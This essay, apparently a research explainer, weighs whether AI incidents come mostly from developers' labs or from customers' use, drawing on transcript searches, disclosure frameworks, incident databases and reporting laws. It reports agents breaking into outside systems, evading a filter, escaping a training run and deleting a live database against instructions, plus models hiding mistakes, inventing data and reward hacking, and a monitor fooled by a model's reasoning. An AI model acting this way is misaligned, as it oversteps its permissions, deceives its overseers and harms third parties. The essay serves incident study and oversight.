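Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe.

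This is fairly good evidence that such break-ins were rare at Anthropic outside cyber tests. All four happened in evaluations that the same outside partner had built. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes them to a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than to four independent model failures. That may explain how the models got onto the internet, but Anthropic's reruns suggest that the models' own behaviour contributed to the break-ins.

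A search by an AI system can also fail in ways that are hard to notice. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's chain of thought for sabotage and extreme recklessness, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The monitor concluded from the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. A different system reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, but it was also a Claude model and could have made the same kind of mistake.

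The wider search makes the rate of break-ins look much lower, though the break-ins counted are nearly the same. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while seven out of 481 million is about one in 69 million. The first total includes only runs in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet, and the second includes almost everything the company had on file.

### From an episode in the logs to a public report

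On September 26, Mills reported tens of thousands of episodes, the largest figure from developers' logs. An episode can be an agent taking over a website, leaving its sandbox, setting up a message board, prompting itself, or trying, successfully or not, to get past a guardrail or a monitor. The total could therefore count a hijacked website and a blocked attempt to leave a sandbox equally.

Later coverage in Mother Jones, *Rest assured* (2026), describes the episodes as behaviour that the companies facilitate for internal safety testing, but Mills's total also includes episodes from real-world use. There is no similar figure from deployers' own logs.

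Someone still has to decide which episodes the public hears about. OpenAI set up a procedure for this in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which it published on September 16. As Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, explain, any employee may flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams then review it and put it on one of three tracks:

- "Ready for disclosure": OpenAI reports the case publicly within six business days.
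- "Minor investigation": it reports the case within 12 business days.
- "Larger investigation": it takes longer, generally because the case is complex and involves third parties.

OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but it can delay releasing details for legal or security reasons. Employees who think the company should disclose a case can appeal to senior leadership if their colleagues overrule them. An older OpenAI policy already let staff report intentional violations of its AI safety rules. The new channel also covers cases where a model misbehaves without any employee breaking a rule.

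Its main weakness is that the company makes every decision internally. The slowest track will also generally handle the cases most likely to have hurt outsiders, who may need to change their passwords or check their data. Deadlines also don't help if nobody notices the event.

OpenAI published six reports with the framework, and outsiders could hardly have discovered most of the behaviour in them. In one case, OpenAI found 27 summaries of an unreleased model's work in which the model had inserted instructions to ignore developers' messages. In another, models hid mistakes and invented missing data during training. An outsider might have come across files that agents uploaded to public hosting sites, but would probably not have known that they came from an OpenAI agent.

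OpenAI writes that it observed all six behaviours in the previous six months. According to Fried and Sabin, the earliest incident happened in October. If both are right, OpenAI took more than four months to notice that incident.

### METR's catalogue of 44 agent incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* shows what a careful outside body can collect when developers hold most of the evidence. It covers cases in which an agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intention. Tests designed to provoke misbehaviour are excluded. In June 2026 it had 44 incidents from these sources:

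| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models | 21 |
| METR's own tests of models that developers shared with it | 18 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that took part in METR's assessment and shared cases anonymously | 2 |

METR believes that most of the 24 cases from Anthropic's and OpenAI's publications happened during real use. This is weaker evidence than it seems that incidents come from use and not from testing, because "real use" can include work by a developer's own staff, and METR knows about these cases only from the two developers' own publications.

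None of the 44 incidents in the catalogue came from the records of an independent deployer, such as a bank or a software firm that had bought an agent, so the catalogue can't show that deployers have few incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched users' posts on X and found 698 incidents in five months, though the evidence for each one was much weaker.

The numbers from each source also depend on what people chose to publish or include. Anthropic's system cards describe such cases in detail, so Anthropic supplies 21 of the 24 public ones. This doesn't mean its agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. METR's own tests produced more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating, but it included only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review.

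METR found elements of both overreach and deception in 25 of the 44 incidents, but no agent took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. That may be right, but an agent that had erased its logs would probably not be in the catalogue. METR accepts that there may have been much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

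### Who noticed first

The dates of the main 2026 cases are better evidence about detection. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the July attack itself, which was unusual. The wiki incident became public when researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

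Parekh describes a similar case at a United Nations trade data site. An independent report using data from the research firm Transluce found that OpenAI's agents had accessed the site more than 16,000 times and evaded a filter that was blocking their requests. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands* gives the dates for the Australian government website and the September training run. The blog AI Central gives the dates for a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to a website about unsolved murders in Philadelphia.

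| Case | When it happened | When someone found it | When those affected, or the public, heard | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 9–13 | During the attack | OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21 | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | From April | July 24 | July 27 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's fourth break-in | January | August | Before Anthropic published the case | Anthropic |
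| False tip about a murder | July | September 28 | October 7 | Anthropic |
| Breach of an Australian government website | Early July or before | Unclear | OpenAI took 84 days to notify the agency | Apparently OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents' posts on a German wiki | Earlier in 2026 | Unclear | September 4 | Outside researchers published it first |
| OpenAI agents on a UN data site | April to June | Unclear | September 26 | Outside researchers published it first |
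| OpenAI agent's escape from a training run | September 20 | Within 15 minutes | By September 26 | OpenAI's monitoring |

In five of the eight rows, the developer seems to have noticed the incident first. Only Hugging Face clearly detected an attack on its own systems before the developer told it. If developers had not looked for these cases and reported them, most would probably still be unknown. Better detection and more disclosure must therefore account for much of the rise in published laboratory incidents.

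Victims are probably no better at identifying the cause when a customer's agent breaks into their systems. The intruder looks much the same to them, and the developer is unlikely to search the customer's logs afterwards. The cause has also been hard to identify in some known cases. Wikimedia believes that millions of requests from OpenAI's agents may have contributed to a partial outage in May of Wikidata, its database of facts. People could see that the service was failing without knowing that AI agents might be involved.

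The dates also help to separate slow detection from slow notification. In the case of the Philadelphia tip, Anthropic told the police nine days after it found the incident, according to AI Central's own dates, although AI Central describes a two-month gap between discovery and notification. Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the incident. The 84 days in the Australian case are harder to interpret, because they may include both time before OpenAI discovered the breach and time when it knew and said nothing.

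### Reasons to publish and reasons to keep quiet

Developers can benefit from disclosing incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company hoped its reports would inform shared standards and regulations. Publishing first also lets a company explain an event in its own words, which OpenAI could not do with the wiki.

AI Central argues, more cynically, that news coverage exaggerates rare events and that the laboratories benefit from being the loudest voices about the risks of their own technology. It also notes that AI companies retained about 234 AI policy lobbyists in the first half of 2026. If the blog is right, developers may publish too many trivial incidents, which would inflate their share of the total.

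A wish to influence policy doesn't explain OpenAI's behaviour well, though it is a plausible motive. OpenAI left others to reveal the takeover of a wiki, which a company that wanted to cause alarm would be unlikely to do. According to the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI also kept its July report about a misbehaving internal model off its official account because it worried the report would look like self-promotional hype. Fear of seeming to boast can therefore discourage disclosure too.

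Developers probably have stronger reasons to stay silent about incidents than to disclose them. Disclosure carries legal risk, and it can alarm customers and slow a company down while its competitors carry on. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Mother Jones that protecting the public would require weakening the incentives that profit and geopolitical competition create to keep developing AI. The magazine concludes that without this change, the public is relying on the industry to regulate itself.

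Deployers have fewer reasons than developers to disclose incidents, and most of the same reasons not to. A bank, for example, gains no influence over AI policy by admitting that its AI agent paid the wrong person. It may complain privately to its supplier to get a fix or a refund, but it has little reason to tell anyone else unless customers have already noticed.

Victims vary in how willing and able they are to report an incident. Hugging Face had customers to warn and could present itself as the target of what its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called an "attack unlike anything we've seen before". A small company that reported an incident might have to admit that an agent got in by guessing a weak password, one of the basic techniques that Anthropic's models used. Anthropic has not named the organisations its models entered. The ChatGPT users whose images leaked can't complain if they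 don't know about the leak.

These incentives suggest that the same kind of break-in is more likely to become public if it happens in a large developer's test than in a deployer's ordinary work, but nobody has measured the difference.

### Why developers' counts may also be too low

Someone who thinks that laboratories really do have more incidents can reply that developers also miss or hide many of their own, and much of the evidence supports this. Anthropic's first search found only three of the four break-ins it now knows about. Outside researchers revealed two of OpenAI's cases, and California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents about three times as often as it had disclosed. A developer that has never searched its old runs could have records of similar incidents without knowing it.

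Keeping complete logs is also much easier than reading them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attributed the company's slow disclosures partly to the need to understand "petabytes of agent activity logs". A petabyte is a million gigabytes, so only another AI system could read most of these logs. Anthropic's experience shows that such a system can miss things.

The reply gives good reason not to treat developers' published counts as complete. It doesn't show that developers have more incidents than deployers, because deployers' counts are too low as well. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler told organisations using AI agents that OpenAI's and Anthropic's July disclosures did "not establish an industry pattern". Many more disclosures have followed, but mostly from the same two developers, so they are still weak evidence about everyone else.

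### Open-weight models

A developer's logs don't cover models that other people run on their own hardware, but tests can at least show how these models tend to behave. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026, has 17 benchmarks and results for 78 models, though not every model has results on every benchmark. One benchmark measures reward hacking, here meaning how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. Gray Swan ran it on 20 models and averaged the results over 25 scenarios.

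OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. iAfrica, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, notes that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. But two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 50.9% and 62.8% of runs, so whether a model is open explains only part of the difference.

The contrast was clearer for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. When allowed up to 15 attempts, testers compromised Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. A company that let Nemotron read its email without extra protection would be taking a considerable risk. If an attack succeeded, Nvidia would have no log of it, and the company using the model might not recognise what had happened.

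Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, says that organisations hosting an open-weight model themselves want "reasonable alignment built in" by default. These organisations can add their own filters and monitoring, so the test results don't predict how often a well-protected system would fail. The results also don't measure how many people use these models for risky work. Still, given these results, it is unsafe to assume that open-weight models cause few incidents just because few have been reported.

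Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations and controls the findings. It is not entirely separate from the companies it tests, since it develops other benchmarks with Nvidia and Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Its results are still a reason not to rank developers by how many incidents they disclose. OpenAI has published a long list of incidents, yet its GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate. That model came out after those incidents, however, and may behave better than the models involved. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in well over half of its runs, but only one of the best-documented break-ins of 2026, at Epoch AI's website, reportedly involved a Google model.

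## How to test a claim about where incidents come from

Two people could agree that developers now find and publish more of their incidents than customers do of theirs, and still disagree about where most incidents come from. One may count database entries while the other counts people harmed, or one may mean the total number of incidents while the other means the risk per use. Simple arithmetic settles some of these disputes and shows which missing numbers would settle the rest.

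### Correcting a count for uneven reporting

Suppose a database holds D incidents from developers' laboratories and U incidents from everywhere else. Let p be the capture probability for laboratory incidents, meaning the chance that one that happened ends up in the database, and let q be the same chance for all other incidents. If p is one in ten, each laboratory entry stands for about ten real incidents, so D divided by p estimates how many there really were. U divided by q does the same for the others. The true laboratory share is therefore:

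laboratory share = (D ÷ p) ÷ (D ÷ p + U ÷ q)

For example, a database might have 10 laboratory entries and 90 others. If it captures 5% of laboratory incidents and 30% of the others, the real numbers are about 200 and 300, and the laboratory share is 40% instead of 10%. Capture probabilities of 1% and 6% would also give 40%, because multiplying or dividing both probabilities by the same number doesn't change the share. The correction therefore requires only a guess at how many times more likely one kind of incident is to be captured than the other, which is easier than guessing either probability.

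The labelled set in the AI Incident Database has 22 pre-deployment incidents and 958 post-deployment ones. If we treat these labels as a rough guide to laboratory and other incidents, the formula gives these results:

| How many times likelier the database is to capture other incidents | Laboratory share |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 2% |
| 5 times | 10% |
| 10 times | 19% |
| 20 times | 31% |
| 44 times | 50% |
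| 100 times | 70% |

Laboratories would account for half of all incidents if their incidents were about 44 times less likely to be recorded than others (958 ÷ 22). The six filters could produce a difference that large, but there are several reasons to doubt that they do.

Even if the database captured every incident outside laboratories, it would have to capture fewer than 2.3% of those inside. It misses many incidents outside. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 incidents with "agent" in the title in AIAAIC and 16 in the AI Incident Database. Only six were in both, so the AI Incident Database held 30% of AIAAIC's 20. Both databases depend on the news, so the figure for all incidents is probably lower. If the database captured 30% of incidents outside laboratories, it would have to capture fewer than 0.7% of those inside, and its 22 laboratory entries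 would stand for about 3,200 real incidents.

If q were lower, a laboratory majority would require even more hidden laboratory incidents. Mengesha and colleagues cite survey research from 2005 to 2017 in which about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. Few complaints lead to a news story. If q were 4.8% for everything outside laboratories, a laboratory majority would require about 20,000 laboratory incidents, nearly all of them unknown to the public.

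There is less evidence about p. California's allegations imply that OpenAI had disclosed about one in three of its losses of control. If p were that high, q would have to be above 14, which is impossible. But the one-in-three figure comes from late 2026, after months of pressure on the company, and it leaves out anything OpenAI never noticed. Editors had probably added all the labelled incidents by November 2025, when developers were searching and publishing less, so a p below 1% is believable for that period. It is harder to believe that there were thousands of laboratory incidents that harmed somebody, because agents were also less capable then.

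The figure of 44 is uncertain because 22 is a small number and the labels fit badly. If another 22 incidents labelled post-deployment actually happened inside developers, as the outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) may have, the threshold would fall to about 21. If half of the original 22 were coding errors rather than laboratory accidents, it would rise to about 88.

Using one value of q for everything outside laboratories is also crude. Suppose the database records half of all incidents of some kinds, such as fatal crashes, but only 1% of others, such as unfair credit scores. If 900 of the 958 entries are from the first group and 58 from the second, they represent 1,800 and 5,800 incidents, so the less visible kinds account for most of the real total. Allmendinger and colleagues describe a bias towards large, English-speaking companies, which should also make q lower relative to p, since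 the best-known developers fit that description and many deployers don't.

For AI incidents of every kind, then, a laboratory majority is possible but very unlikely.

### When the question is only about unauthorised agents

The answer is much less certain if we leave out scams, fake images and crashes, and count only incidents in which an agent did something nobody had authorised. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, groups the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute together because in each, a model acted against real systems without specific authorisation.

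Adding Anthropic's four break-ins to the 27 cases that OpenAI had disclosed by the time of the lawsuit gives a rough count of 31 laboratory cases. The number of other cases depends heavily on which record we use.

Wang and colleagues examined 695 incidents involving deployed agents, drawn from June 17, 2026 copies of AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database. In 261 of these, an agent went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. That category is broad enough to include an image tool that lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot. In 91 of the 261, the agent was working largely on its own, which is closer to the question here. In one of these, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31.

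*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test. It collects 487 public records of agent-related events up to September 5, 2026, and separates real harm from demonstrations of what could go wrong. In 34 records, an agent built on generative AI caused real harm by its own action, without an attacker to trigger it. The researchers work for a company that sells security for agents and acknowledge this as a conflict of interest.

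Shaffer Shane and colleagues' 698 incidents from posts on X are the loosest record.

| Record of other cases | Other cases | Laboratory share before correction | Ratio of q to p at which laboratories reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues: real harm without an attacker | 34 | 48% | 1.1 |
| Wang and colleagues: agents that overstepped while working largely alone | 91 | 25% | 2.9 |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues: posts on X | 698 | 4% | 23 |

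These comparisons are rough because the records cover different periods and some of the 34 cases may themselves be laboratory incidents. The 31 laboratory cases also include losses of control that may have harmed nobody, so comparing them with a list limited to real harm is unfair. If, hypothetically, only 10 of the 31 did real harm, the ratio in the top row would be 3.4.

Searching also misses relevant incidents already in a database. Wang and colleagues checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records their search had left out, and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search had missed about 228 relevant incidents and found about three-quarters of the total.

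A ratio of three is far more believable than one of 44, but laboratories probably still don't hold a majority of these cases in late 2026. If p is now about one in three, as California's figures imply for OpenAI, databases would have to capture 98% of customers' cases to produce a ratio of 2.9. If p is only 5%, perhaps because most developers publish nothing, they would still have to capture about 15%. That seems high for deleted files and unwanted purchases, which people mostly complain about to friends or to the supplier. Many more user reports also turn up when someone looks for them. The Loss of Control Observatory, which collects cases from X, counted more than 300 for July 2026 alone, almost double the number in June, according to *Sharp rise in incidents of AI escaping users' control, research finds*, a summary by the news aggregator AInauten.

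Narrowing the question further can reverse the result. Tests account for nearly all public cases of an agent breaking into an outsider's systems without being asked to. Suppose ten such cases came from tests and one from a customer. Tests would then account for 91% of known cases before any correction, and they would make up less than half of all cases only if test cases were more than ten times as likely to become known as customer cases. That could easily be true, because developers now search for such cases and victims often can't recognise them. So it is fair to say that most *known* break-ins of this kind come from testing, but not that most such break-ins do.

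### Testing a claim about "all" incidents

One incident can disprove the claim that all AI incidents come from developers' own tests and internal use. The evidence must show that harm occurred, that an AI system caused it, and that someone other than the developer had put the system to use.

A case from July 2025 meets all three conditions. A coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, even though the company's founder had repeatedly told it not to change anything. Kumar et al. and Wang et al. both include the case, and Kumar et al. class it as real data loss. The founder was a customer using a released product for ordinary work.

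*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) lists more cases of this kind. In one, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol got a folder's location wrong and deleted a user's entire home directory. This is a useful counterexample because the same model took part in the attack on Hugging Face. In another, an agent called OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta. She believed it had lost her instruction to wait for approval when it summarised its conversation history.

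The AWS outage was more disruptive, but it is a weaker counterexample. According to Wang and colleagues, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. The people who lost the service had never used the agent. But Amazon both built and deployed Kiro, so a defender of the claim can count the outage as part of a developer's own operations.

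Someone defending a claim about where all incidents come from could reply that the Replit agent was badly designed, but that would change the claim from one about where incidents happen to one about what causes them. Before looking for counterexamples, anyone testing such a claim should ask its supporter to choose one meaning.

Showing that a kind of incident never happens is much harder than showing that it does. Suppose nobody has reported a deployer's AI agent, such as a bank's, breaking into another company. If each such incident had a 2% chance of becoming public (an invented figure), the chance that none of 50 incidents would become public is about 36% (0.98^50). It would take about 150 incidents for the chance of no incident becoming public to fall to one in 20.

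A lack of reports is still weak evidence that no incidents occurred. Someone who initially thought zero incidents and 50 incidents equally likely should raise their probability of zero to only about 73% after hearing nothing. If each incident had a 20% chance of being reported, hearing nothing would be nearly conclusive, because all 50 would go unreported only about once in 70,000 times. This calculation assumes that reports are independent. In practice, one disclosure often prompts others, so long periods without reports are more common than it suggests.

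Abraham and colleagues, for example, found 46 months between January 2019 and February 2025 in which the AI Incident Database had no incidents involving self-driving cars. They say companies reported at least one collision to California in each of those 46 months. So they call the earliest phase in their framework "No Evidenced Occurrence" and warn readers not to interpret it as proof that no harm happened.

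### Rates and exposure

To compare how dangerous laboratory tests and ordinary use are, we need to divide the number of incidents in each setting by the exposure in that setting. Kumar and colleagues warn that their registry can't provide exposure figures, since it contains public disclosures and not a sample of everything agents did.

The percentage of records that describe harm doesn't measure how often a type of system causes harm. In the registry, 54% of records about fully autonomous generative systems describe real harm, compared with 8% of those about simple assistants. This difference mainly reflects who wrote the reports. Of the 83 records about assistants, 76 are vulnerability reports or researchers' demonstrations, in which usually nobody gets hurt, so the percentages don't show that autonomy makes agents almost seven times as dangerous.

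Mengesha and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the question before they count anything. The question has four parts: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe. It takes the form "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?"

Their main example is the number of conversations per year in which an American user seeks support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had only two matching entries for 2024, each about one suicide, compared with the 12 for 2025 that represented more than 10,000 harms.

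Of those 12 entries, six were about individuals, three reported safety tests in which researchers got chatbots to give harmful answers, and three described broad patterns. Two of the broad entries account for almost the whole jump. One was based on an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harms such as suicide. The other was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, so part of the jump came from a company publishing a statistic.

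To estimate the real numbers, Mengesha and colleagues worked in steps:

1. They estimated how many Americans used any chatbot each week. The figure rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They applied OpenAI's finding that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This gave the exposure.
3. They multiplied the exposure by the share of such conversations in which ChatGPT responded badly. From OpenAI's charts, they put this at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

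| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching database entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Harms those entries stood for | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | At least 5,000 times as many |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | About 1.7 times as many |
| Estimated conversations at risk (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | About 3 times as many |
| Harmful share of conversations at risk | 60% | 33% | Down by over 40% |

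A newspaper could accurately report a sixfold rise, a rise of several thousandfold or a fall, depending on which row it used. Total harm rose even though the risk per conversation fell, because use grew faster than the chatbots improved.

The fall depends heavily on OpenAI's own assessment of its models, and OpenAI had published nothing comparable for its earliest models of the period. By these estimates, all of the improvement came in the last five months of 2025, so chatbot users were no safer that spring than a year earlier.

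The researchers sort each question into one of four trajectories, based on changes in exposure and in harm per unit of exposure. The examples in the table apply these trajectories to laboratory tests.

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or steady | Rising | Developers run more tests, and a larger share of them harm outsiders |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or steady | Developers run more tests in better-sealed environments |
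| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or steady | Developers run fewer tests, but with more dangerous agents |
| Receding | Falling or steady | Falling | Developers run fewer tests and seal them better |

Because the inputs are uncertain, a computer program draws thousands of possible values for each one and counts how often each trajectory results. For self-harm, the researchers assumed that their harm estimates could be off by a factor of two in either direction, and their exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. The result was "mitigating" in 58.6% of draws, "escalating" in 9.8% and "unclassifiable" in 31.6%, so their preferred answer, "mitigating", is only somewhat more likely than not.

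The method works better when reporting the harm is mandatory. American rules require companies to report automated-vehicle crashes above certain thresholds, and reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. The distance driven rose faster, from about 57 million miles to an estimated 187 million, so reported crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The program assigned 91% to "mitigating". Many of these cars belong to the companies that develop and operate them, so this is one case where a developer's crash rate as an operator is reasonably well known.

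The method mostly fails for deliberate misuse. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify deepfake investment scams or AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms, because attackers don't disclose their attempts and few people report failed ones. Misuse makes up a large part of the public databases, so much of what users do with AI has no rate to compare with one measured in a laboratory.

For unauthorised agents, a fair comparison needs the same measure for testing and for customers' tasks. For testing, it could be the share of runs each year that end with an agent inside an outsider's system, out of all runs in which the agent has a hacking task and a possible route to the internet. For customers, it could be the same share of tasks in which an agent has permission to change live systems.

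Anthropic has published part of the answer to the laboratory question, but the rate depends on whether one counts break-ins or incidents. The figures from its first search, quoted in Willison (2026), give one break-in per 23,500 runs but one incident per 47,000, because four of the six break-ins hit the same organisation and count as one incident. All the known break-ins happened in one outside partner's evaluations, so the number of runs in those evaluations would be a more useful denominator than the number in all of Anthropic's tests.

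The necessary figures for customers' tasks aren't public, but an invented example shows why they matter. Suppose developers conduct a million risky test runs a year and one in 23,500 leads to a break-in, while customers give agents a billion tasks and one in ten million does. A test run is then more than 400 times as likely to lead to a break-in as a customer's task, yet tests cause only about 43 break-ins, while customers' tasks cause 100. Laboratories can therefore be the more dangerous setting even if most break-ins happen elsewhere.

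### Weighting incidents by severity

Counting each entry once gives a single mistaken purchase the same weight as a fraud with thousands of victims. Kumar and colleagues point out that a malware campaign gets one record in their registry however many people it affects. In Mengesha and colleagues' analysis, 21 entries about deepfake investment scams in 2025 represented between 23 and 970,166 people who lost money.

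Weighting can reverse a ranking, as a comparison of these scams with the self-harm conversations shows.

| How we count 2025 | Investment scams | Chatbots and self-harm | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database entries | 21 | 12 | Scams |
| Harms, lowest estimate | 23 | 10,014 | Self-harm |
| Harms, highest estimate | 970,166 | 110,025 | Scams |

The order changes twice even though the entries stay the same. It could change again if we weighted the harms, since losing savings and receiving a dangerous answer during a crisis are different kinds of harm, and a suicide is worse than either.

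Weighting incidents by severity can also change how large a share appears to come from laboratories. If 10 laboratory incidents count for 20 points each and 100 incidents among users count for one point each, laboratories have 9% of the incidents but two-thirds of the points. The result then depends almost entirely on the choice of weights. A scale based on deaths and injuries would rank incidents involving chatbots and vehicles far above the break-ins of 2026.

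A scale based on what agents were willing to do would probably give the opposite order. METR, for example, scores agents on how far they knowingly exceeded their task and what they did to hide it. In five of its 44 cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. On this scale, an agent that lies about a small shortcut can rank above one that wipes years of photographs because it misunderstood. Both kinds of scale are reasonable, but METR's kind is mainly useful for judging future danger and shouldn't be used to decide which source has done more damage.

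Severity also affects p and q. Journalists are more likely to cover a fatal crash than a dented bumper, so records of the worst physical accidents are probably more complete than records of minor ones. A claim about the most serious crashes therefore needs less correction than one about all crashes. This doesn't hold for every grave harm, since a family may never learn, for example, that a relative had confided in a chatbot before a suicide.

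### Five questions to ask

Suppose someone claims that AI agents are more dangerous in developers' labs than in customers' hands. These questions would help test that claim and other claims about where incidents come from.

1. *In which sense do the incidents come from laboratories?* The claim seems to be about place. If its supporter also counts every customer's accident that involved a flawed model, it has become a claim about cause and needs different evidence.
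2. *Which incidents count?* Break-ins, deleted files and blocked escape attempts give very different totals. The same definition has to apply to laboratories and customers, and "dangerous" needs a stated measure of severity.
3. *Which record does the evidence come from?* A developer's report may include a harmless loss of control that no news-based database would accept. The dates matter too, because a list that ends in June 2026 leaves out the July break-ins.
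4. *How likely was each kind of incident to be recorded?* A rough ratio is enough. If the conclusion survives when customers' incidents are anywhere from a tenth as likely to ten times as likely to become known, uneven reporting probably doesn't explain it.
5. *How much exposure was there?* "More dangerous" means more harm per run or per task, so the claim needs the number of test runs and the number of comparable customer tasks. Without the second number, its supporter can show that laboratory tests are dangerous, but not that they are more dangerous than ordinary use.

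## What incident-reporting laws will add to the record

Public incident records depend on what journalists find interesting and what companies choose to publish. A legal duty to report should make them less dependent on both, as California's collision reports did for self-driving cars. California and the European Union already impose such a duty on some AI companies, and New York and Illinois will follow on January 1, 2027. But these laws probably won't settle where incidents come from, because the American ones bind only developers and mostly cover harms far worse than the break-ins of 2026.

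### Who must report, and what counts

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to frontier developers. These are companies or people who have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event count:

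- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- A developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

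A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

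The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, use the same four triggers but allow only 72 hours to report, counted from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

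The EU's AI Act creates two separate incident-reporting duties. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Mengesha and colleagues explain that deployers have reporting duties for high-risk systems but not for general-purpose models.

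Both articles concern "serious incidents", which the Act defines much more broadly than the American laws define critical safety incidents. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One unfair rejection by a hiring system could qualify if it broke discrimination law.

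| Law | In force | Who reports | Usual deadline | Who receives the report | What the law requires authorities to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Frontier developers | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Frontier developers | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
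| Illinois, SB 315 | January 1, 2027 | Frontier developers | 72 hours | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general | Anonymised yearly summary from 2029 |
| EU, Article 55 | August 2, 2025 | Providers of models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office | No individual reports |
| EU, Article 73 | August 2, 2026, but with little effect yet | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | 15 days, less for the gravest cases | National authorities | No individual reports |

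No authority appears to have published a count yet. The states will send their summaries to lawmakers and the governor, and the reports themselves are exempt from public-records requests.

A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models makes the vague deadline in Article 55 more precise. Companies that sign it agree to send a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

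### How the EU's delay affects Article 73

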